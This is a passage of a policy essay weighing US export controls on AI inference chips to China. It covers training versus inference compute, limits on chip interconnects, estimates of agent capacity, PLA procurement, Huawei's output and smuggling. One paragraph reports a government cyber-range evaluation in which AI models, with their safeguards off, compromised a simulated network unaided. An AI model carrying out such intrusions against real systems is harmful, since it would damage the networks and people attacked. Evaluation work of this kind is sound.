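A Chinese company can get better results from a model it already has, including one published by another company, by using more inference compute at deployment. Ord argues that this makes access to a model's parameters less important and access to inference compute more important. But the company needs the extra compute every time it uses the model. If every task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks.

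The amount of compute required matters much less for a few important tasks. Ord's essay for Forethought gives the example of a model trained on 10 trillion tokens that writes 1,000 tokens per answer. It would have to answer about 10 billion questions before deployment used as much compute as pre-training. A user with a single question could therefore use a billion times the normal amount of inference compute and still use less than pre-training did, although the answer would probably stop improving long before that.

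Using inference during training undermines the exemption more directly, because the exempt chips help build a new model. The developer needs to generate the rollouts or synthetic data only once, and anything the model learns from them stays in its parameters.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go without human examples. During training, the model played against itself, searching through possible moves to play better than it could without search. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the results of that search, and repeated the process with the improved model. After 40 days and 29 million games, it reached a rating of 5,185 with search, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search it still reached 3,055, roughly the level of a professional. Much of its skill therefore took little compute to use, but its strongest play still required heavy inference in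 every game.

Ord thinks a similar cycle might work for language models but noted in October 2025 that no laboratory had visibly succeeded with it. Ruiloba Portilla reached a similar view in August 2026. Developers are making models smaller relative to the compute used to train them, and inference is getting cheaper. Both trends would help such a cycle, but it is impossible to tell from public data whether anyone is running one.

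Evidence suggests that many of the gains from reasoning models continue to require a lot of inference compute. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 34 percentage points above the earlier model on which Anthropic probably based it. At equal output length, it led by only 6 points, and the other 28 came from writing up to 30 times as many tokens. On GPQA Diamond, 9 points of the lead remained at equal length and 15 came from longer output. Reinforcement learning had mostly taught the model to make good use of more inference, so a developer that trains such a model also needs the chips to run it.

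Supporters of export controls can take this as a reason to restrict inference chips, since a shortage would limit both the training and the use of reasoning models. But Ord also expects export controls to become less effective as inference matters more, because companies can spread inference over many smaller sites and suppliers.

### Whether hardware can keep the two uses apart

Buyers can use the H20 for training as well as inference, which makes an exemption for inference chips harder to defend. IFP notes that the chip has links of up to 900 gigabytes a second, so buyers can connect H20s into effective training clusters.

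The best-known claim that a company has done this concerns Hunyuan-Large, a 389-billion-parameter model that Tencent published in November 2024. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) wrote in *Whack-a-Chip* that Tencent's README, the introductory document published with the code, "explicitly states" that Tencent trained the model on H20s. The copy of the README on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, is less conclusive, because its section on training hardware says "Tested on H20" and then lists how many chips a user needs for fine-tuning (adapting the finished model with further training). IFP repeats the claim but concedes that these instructions cover only fine-tuning.

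Gupta and colleagues also found that Tencent's code uses Nvidia's communication software, a number format that Nvidia's older chips do not support, and a networking feature that Nvidia reserves for data-centre chips. This is consistent with the H20, but also with the A100 and H100, both of which Tencent has said it used for other projects. In July 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) told the Commerce Department that Tencent "reportedly" trained the model on H20s. The README is good evidence that Tencent fine-tuned Hunyuan-Large on H20s, but weak evidence that it pre-trained the model on them.

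Tencent could have trained the model on H20s, however. IFP puts the training compute at 3.5 × 10^24 operations and calculates that 2,700 H20s would have taken four to nine months. 10,000 H20s running at 40% of their 16-bit capacity would take about ten weeks. A run of 10^26 operations would take 100,000 H20s more than six months, even if the larger cluster also ran at 40%. The H20 is therefore an inefficient training chip, but a company with enough H20s could still train a large model.

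Some researchers want to restrict the connections between chips instead of the chips' arithmetic speed. In 2024, RAND researchers proposed a "fixed set", in which each chip would communicate at full speed only with a small group of chips chosen in advance. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests using fixed sets and bandwidth limits to prevent unauthorised training. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses location tracking, which addresses smuggling but would not reveal whether a chip was training a model or running one.

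Confining chips to fixed sets would seriously hinder pre-training, which depends on fast links among thousands of chips, but would do much less to stop rollouts. A set has to be large enough to hold a modern model to be useful for inference. Eight H20s have 768 GB of memory in total, enough for Hunyuan-Large at one byte per parameter. Each set could generate rollouts on its own and send the text to a training cluster elsewhere. A rollout of 10,000 tokens takes up only tens of kilobytes.

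Even a small set of H20s could do some training. Tencent's README gives a minimum of 32 H20s for full fine-tuning of Hunyuan-Large and eight for LoRA, a less demanding method that trains a small number of added parameters. Those figures are for texts of about 2,000 tokens, but long chains of reasoning would need more memory.

A strict limit on the set's outside connection would have more effect on reinforcement learning, because the chips must receive new parameters as the model improves. Hunyuan-Large, which takes up 389 GB at one byte per parameter, would take about five minutes to send at 10 gigabits a second, but more than three and a half days at 10 megabits a second. The slower connection could still carry ordinary chatbot traffic, since text takes up so little space. A developer could partly get around the limit by updating the model less often, or by sending only the small number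 of parameters that LoRA changes.

Such a limit would not stop the chips from producing synthetic data. The model does not change while it writes the data, so the chips need no new parameters. They receive prompts and return text, as they do when serving customers.

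## Whether more inference chips bring economic and military advantage

Even if inference chips did nothing to improve China's models, its supply of them would still limit how widely it could use the models it has. A chip can generate only so many tokens a second, so the number of chips determines how many people an AI service can reach and how many AI agents can run at once.

### From chips to agents

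Suppose a company runs agents on the 70-billion-parameter model used in earlier examples, at one byte per parameter, on servers with eight chips each. Each agent generates 50 tokens a second and has a key-value cache of 5 GB, roughly what a conventional model of this size needs for 30,000 tokens of text. The chips achieve half their peak memory bandwidth. To generate one token for every agent, a server must read the parameters once and each agent's cache once, and it must do this 50 times a second.

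| | Eight H200s | Eight H20s |
|---|---|---|
| Peak memory bandwidth | 38.4 TB/s | 32 TB/s |
| Data the server can read per round | 384 GB | 320 GB |
| Left for caches after reading the parameters | 314 GB | 250 GB |
| Agents running at once | 62 | 50 |
| Tokens a second, all agents together | 3,100 | 2,500 |

On these assumptions, 100,000 H200s could run about 775,000 agents around the clock. The 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies ordered in early 2025 could run about 8.1 million, more than the 6.9 million that 890,000 H200s could run. An H20 supports about 80% as many agents as an H200, even though its arithmetic is much slower.

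The result is sensitive to the assumptions. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) cites industry experts who put normal commercial speeds for frontier models at 70 to more than 200 tokens a second. At 100 tokens a second, the H200 server could run only 24 agents. With caches a tenth of the size, as in DeepSeek's design, it could run up to about 630 agents at the original speed, while the H20 server would run out of arithmetic capacity at fewer than 340. The estimate also leaves out prefill, which would put the H20 further behind because agents read a lot of text.

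Agents use far more capacity than people do. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates from token output per chip that DeepSeek could theoretically serve over 800 million monthly users with 100,000 H200s. In the example above, that would allow each user about 4,200 tokens a day. An agent working continuously writes 4.3 million tokens a day, about as much as a thousand such users. A country with enough chips to give everyone a chatbot could therefore still have far too few for agents.

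### How far exports would close the gap

IFP estimates that with no exports and no smuggling, the US would obtain 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China. It converts every chip into an equivalent number of B300s, Nvidia's flagship when IFP wrote. The lower figure is based on the chips' speed at 8-bit arithmetic. The higher one assumes that American companies make full use of 4-bit arithmetic, which a B300 does three times as fast as 8-bit, and that China can do so only on smuggled chips. The assumption about China is out of date, because Huawei's Ascend 950 supports 4-bit arithmetic.

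IFP modelled nine scenarios for unlimited H200 exports. It assumed Chinese companies would spend as much on H200s as they would have spent on newer Nvidia chips, get 70% as much computing power for the money, and receive up to $15 billion in government subsidies. The American lead would shrink to between 1.3 and 4.0 times on 8-bit arithmetic, or between 2.1 and 6.7 times on 4-bit.

The January 2026 rule caps sales, so its effect should be smaller. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia will produce chips equivalent to 23 million H100s, and Huawei will produce the equivalent of 880,000. According to IFP, about 75% of the world's AI compute is in the US. If the US gets that share of Nvidia's output and China gets all of Huawei's, the American lead is about 20 to 1. Adding 890,000 H200s to China's side cuts that lead to about 10 to 1.

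IAPS calculates that the same 890,000 chips, its estimate of the cap, would raise China's processing power by over 250% relative to its projected 2026 baseline. That implies a baseline below about 356,000 H100 equivalents, much less than Epoch AI's later estimate for Huawei alone. Relative to Epoch AI's figure, the increase would be about 100%. IAPS also says the H200's high-bandwidth memory would make the boost to inference even larger, and this claim is better supported. An H200 has 44% of a B300's 8-bit arithmetic speed but 60% of its memory bandwidth, so estimates based on arithmetic speed understate how much H200 sales would help China run models.

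These estimates cover one year's production. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), puts the American advantage in total capacity at roughly seven to one. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts it at nine to one and argues that such a lead increasingly amounts to a lead in manpower, since the US can run more AI workers in its economy and, if necessary, its military.

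### What the extra capacity would be worth

These ratios don't measure economic output, but rental prices give a crude estimate of the chips' value. IFP gives a median rental price of $22.58 an hour for a server with eight H200s, or about 36 cents per agent per hour in the example above. At that price, 890,000 H200s would rent for about $22 billion a year, a little over 0.1% of China's GDP.

That estimate supports Leicht's view that AI deployment is not yet very valuable, but it is probably too low. Chips would rent for more in a country that is short of them, and customers rent them because they expect to gain more than they pay. If a 36-cent agent could do an hour of skilled work, the same chips would be worth many times more. The economic case for controls therefore depends heavily on how good agents become, and people who expect agents to replace skilled workers within a few years have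 much more reason to worry about these exports.

Chips also allow a country to sell AI services abroad. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and operated a data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips. American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, a difference McGuire attributes mainly to the chip shortage. McGuire thinks three million H200s a year could let Chinese companies compete for foreign customers for the first time.

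A chip shortage in China does much less to stop Chinese models from spreading. Anyone can run a model whose parameters are public, and Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American infrastructure hosts these models. Chip controls can deprive Chinese cloud companies of hosting revenue while Chinese developers still gain users and influence.

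### What the Chinese military is asking for

The best public evidence on military use comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Its April 2026 paper, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick), draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published over three years. In hundreds of them, dating from 2023 to 2026, the PLA sought advanced American-designed AI hardware.

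In May 2025, a PLA laboratory requested sixteen H100s for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling with DeepSeek and Alibaba models. Another notice, two months later, was for a server with H20s for simulations. A 2024 notice was for 10 million core-hours of cloud computing from a supplier that could provide Nvidia V100s or A100s. Other units wanted DeepSeek models for translation, controlling groups of unmanned vehicles, cyber training and propaganda.

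These documents are good evidence that parts of the PLA want American chips, which contradicts Jensen Huang's claim that the Chinese military "simply can't rely" on them. They are much weaker evidence of how widely the PLA uses them. The PLA chose to publish the documents, so its most sensitive projects are presumably missing, and a request does not prove that a supplier delivered anything. Many of the notices also require domestic technology. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they cannot assess how much the PLA uses American chips or make comprehensive claims about its adoption of AI.

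They also describe an indirect route, in which Chinese companies train models on American chips and the PLA then adopts those models. A shortage of inference chips would affect this route only to the extent that it made the models worse.

### Whether military users need many chips

The requests that McFaul and Bresnick describe are small. Sixteen H100s fill two servers, and China would still have that many under any plausible limit on sales. Bresnick notes separately that many PLA requests involve comparatively small sums, and that some applications, especially in computer vision, do not need advanced chips.

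Recent results in cybersecurity strengthen this objection. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) tested two OpenAI models on a simulated company network. Both compromised it unaided in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, since the network had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off and a setup error gave them extra starting access. Still, $168 would rent a single H200 server for only about seven and a half hours. The improvement came from better models, and an attacker with a good enough model would need very few chips.

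Supporters of control can reply that a military wants many attacks at once, or agents that monitor everything constantly. Bresnick thinks a lack of advanced hardware may constrain the PLA's ambition to use AI across all its missions. Volume does matter for such uses, but they need fewer chips than it might seem. In the earlier example, 100,000 agents working continuously would need about 13,000 H200s. China had far more computing power than that by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, about a third of China's total compute, so the total was roughly 2 million.

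Mass surveillance, one of the uses that Heim and Huang said a shortage could hamper, may also fit within that total. If the 70-billion-parameter model read 2,000 tokens a day from each of a billion people, about 4,100 H200s could do the reading at 40% of their arithmetic capacity, which is the limit that matters for prefill. Writing 1,000 tokens of analysis about each person every day would take another 30,000 H200s. Analysing video would take many more.

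In a shortage, the Chinese government could also put military and security users first, taking capacity from shops and chatbot companies long before it had to give up an important military project. A limit on volume would therefore restrict the civilian economy first. It would restrict the military mainly in a long contest between large numbers of AI agents, where each side gains from having more than the other.

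Selling chips to civilians while keeping them from the military would also be difficult. IAPS, like CNAS, doubts that exporters can control who uses the chips once they are in China. If that is right, the US can influence military use only through the total number of chips it sells and the quality of the models China can build.

### Whether China could get the chips elsewhere

Huawei is China's largest designer of AI chips. McGuire estimated in December 2025 that even on very aggressive assumptions, the total computing power of Huawei's chips would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The aggressive case assumed that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate at the time. Epoch AI has since concluded that Huawei made about that many. Its median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, between McGuire's middle and high cases. But the new chips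 are weak, so Huawei's computing power would still be below 4% of Nvidia's, or at most 6%.

Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI models its 2026 output by adding up each source of memory:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory source | Bandwidth per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese-made memory | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 3.2 TB/s |
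| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | Chinese and smuggled HBM | 4 TB/s |

Together, Huawei's chips would have at most 3.9 million terabytes a second of memory bandwidth. If each of Nvidia's 5.9 million chips had only the B300's 8 terabytes a second, Huawei's total would be about 8% of Nvidia's, twice the figure for arithmetic performance. Huawei is still far behind in inference, though less so than in training. The 1.3 million H20s ordered in 2025 would have had a third more memory bandwidth than all the chips Huawei makes in 2026.

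The Ascend 950DT matches the H20's bandwidth, and Epoch AI thinks it may match the B300 in bandwidth per dollar, assuming a price of about $20,000. Chinese companies are already running models on the new Ascends. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Ascend 950 chips handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). This shows that the chips work for a major service, but not that China has enough of them. Bresnick cites reports that officials have told Chinese laboratories to use domestic chips for inference while considering H200s for advanced research, so imported chips may be used for the work that the original controls were meant to prevent.

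China's data centres reflect the shortage. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. They estimated its power capacity by counting cooling units in satellite images, then used Huawei's sales over time to estimate which chips it contains. The site has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, and they found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. The size of a single site matters more for training than for running agents, which a company can do just as well from ten smaller sites.

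Smuggling is the largest gap in the export controls. Epoch AI estimates, with 90% confidence, that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. It combined two estimates, one based on court cases and press reports of diverted chips, the other on the number of black-market sellers in China and how much each sells. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

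Later figures are higher. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis on 4 December, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is about 800,000 B300s or 1.2 million H200s if each server draws the maximum power IFP lists for it. The public evidence is a gap in trade statistics. China records goods by where they were made and Taiwan records them by where it ships them, so Taiwanese servers that reach China through Malaysia count as trade between the two only in China's figures. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. The customs category includes ordinary servers, but the average price of $350,000 to $450,000 suggests that many contained AI chips.

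Smuggling on this scale rivals Huawei's annual production, so a ban on legal sales would leave China with a substantial supply. Even with this smuggling, the US remains far ahead. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If the US has 75%, its lead is about eight to one, in line with Wang and Parrack's estimates. Enforcement may also be improving. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that, since the November 2026 rule, Nvidia has told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries.

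### Efficiency and falling prices

Somala argued that efficiency could cancel out a shortage of chips. If a Chinese company has a fifteenth of an American rival's hardware but needs only a thirtieth of the computation per task, it can do twice as much work:

30 ÷ 15 = 2

The arithmetic is right, but Lin and Heim's doubts about what R1's low price meant apply to the 30-fold lead too. The lead would also have to last, but DeepSeek published R1's parameters and described its methods, so American companies could copy them. Making their own models twice as efficient would cancel China's advantage, and if they copied everything, they would again do 15 times as much work as Chinese companies. Somala's argument works only for discoveries that Chinese companies keep secret or that Americans are slow to adopt. The hardware gap has also grown. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026)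 estimate that Huawei's annual output is roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's and expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

Efficiency gains that everyone shares have a different effect. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Costs have fallen much faster for some tasks. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a 750-fold drop.

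If computation per task falls 13-fold a year, as cost does, a country with a fifteenth of its rival's chips can do any fixed amount of work about 13 months after its rival. With a twenty-fifth, the delay is about 15 months. The real delay would probably be somewhat longer, since part of the fall in cost comes from newer chips that China cannot buy. Controls on inference chips can therefore only postpone a capability that needs a fixed amount of work, such as breaking into a particular network or translating intercepted messages.

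The gap in scale persists because the country with more chips benefits from the same price cuts. After a year, each country can run 13 times as many agents of a given quality than before, but the one with more chips can still run 15 times as many as the other. For companies competing to automate research, or armed forces attacking and defending the same networks, that ratio may matter more than when each side could first run such an agent.
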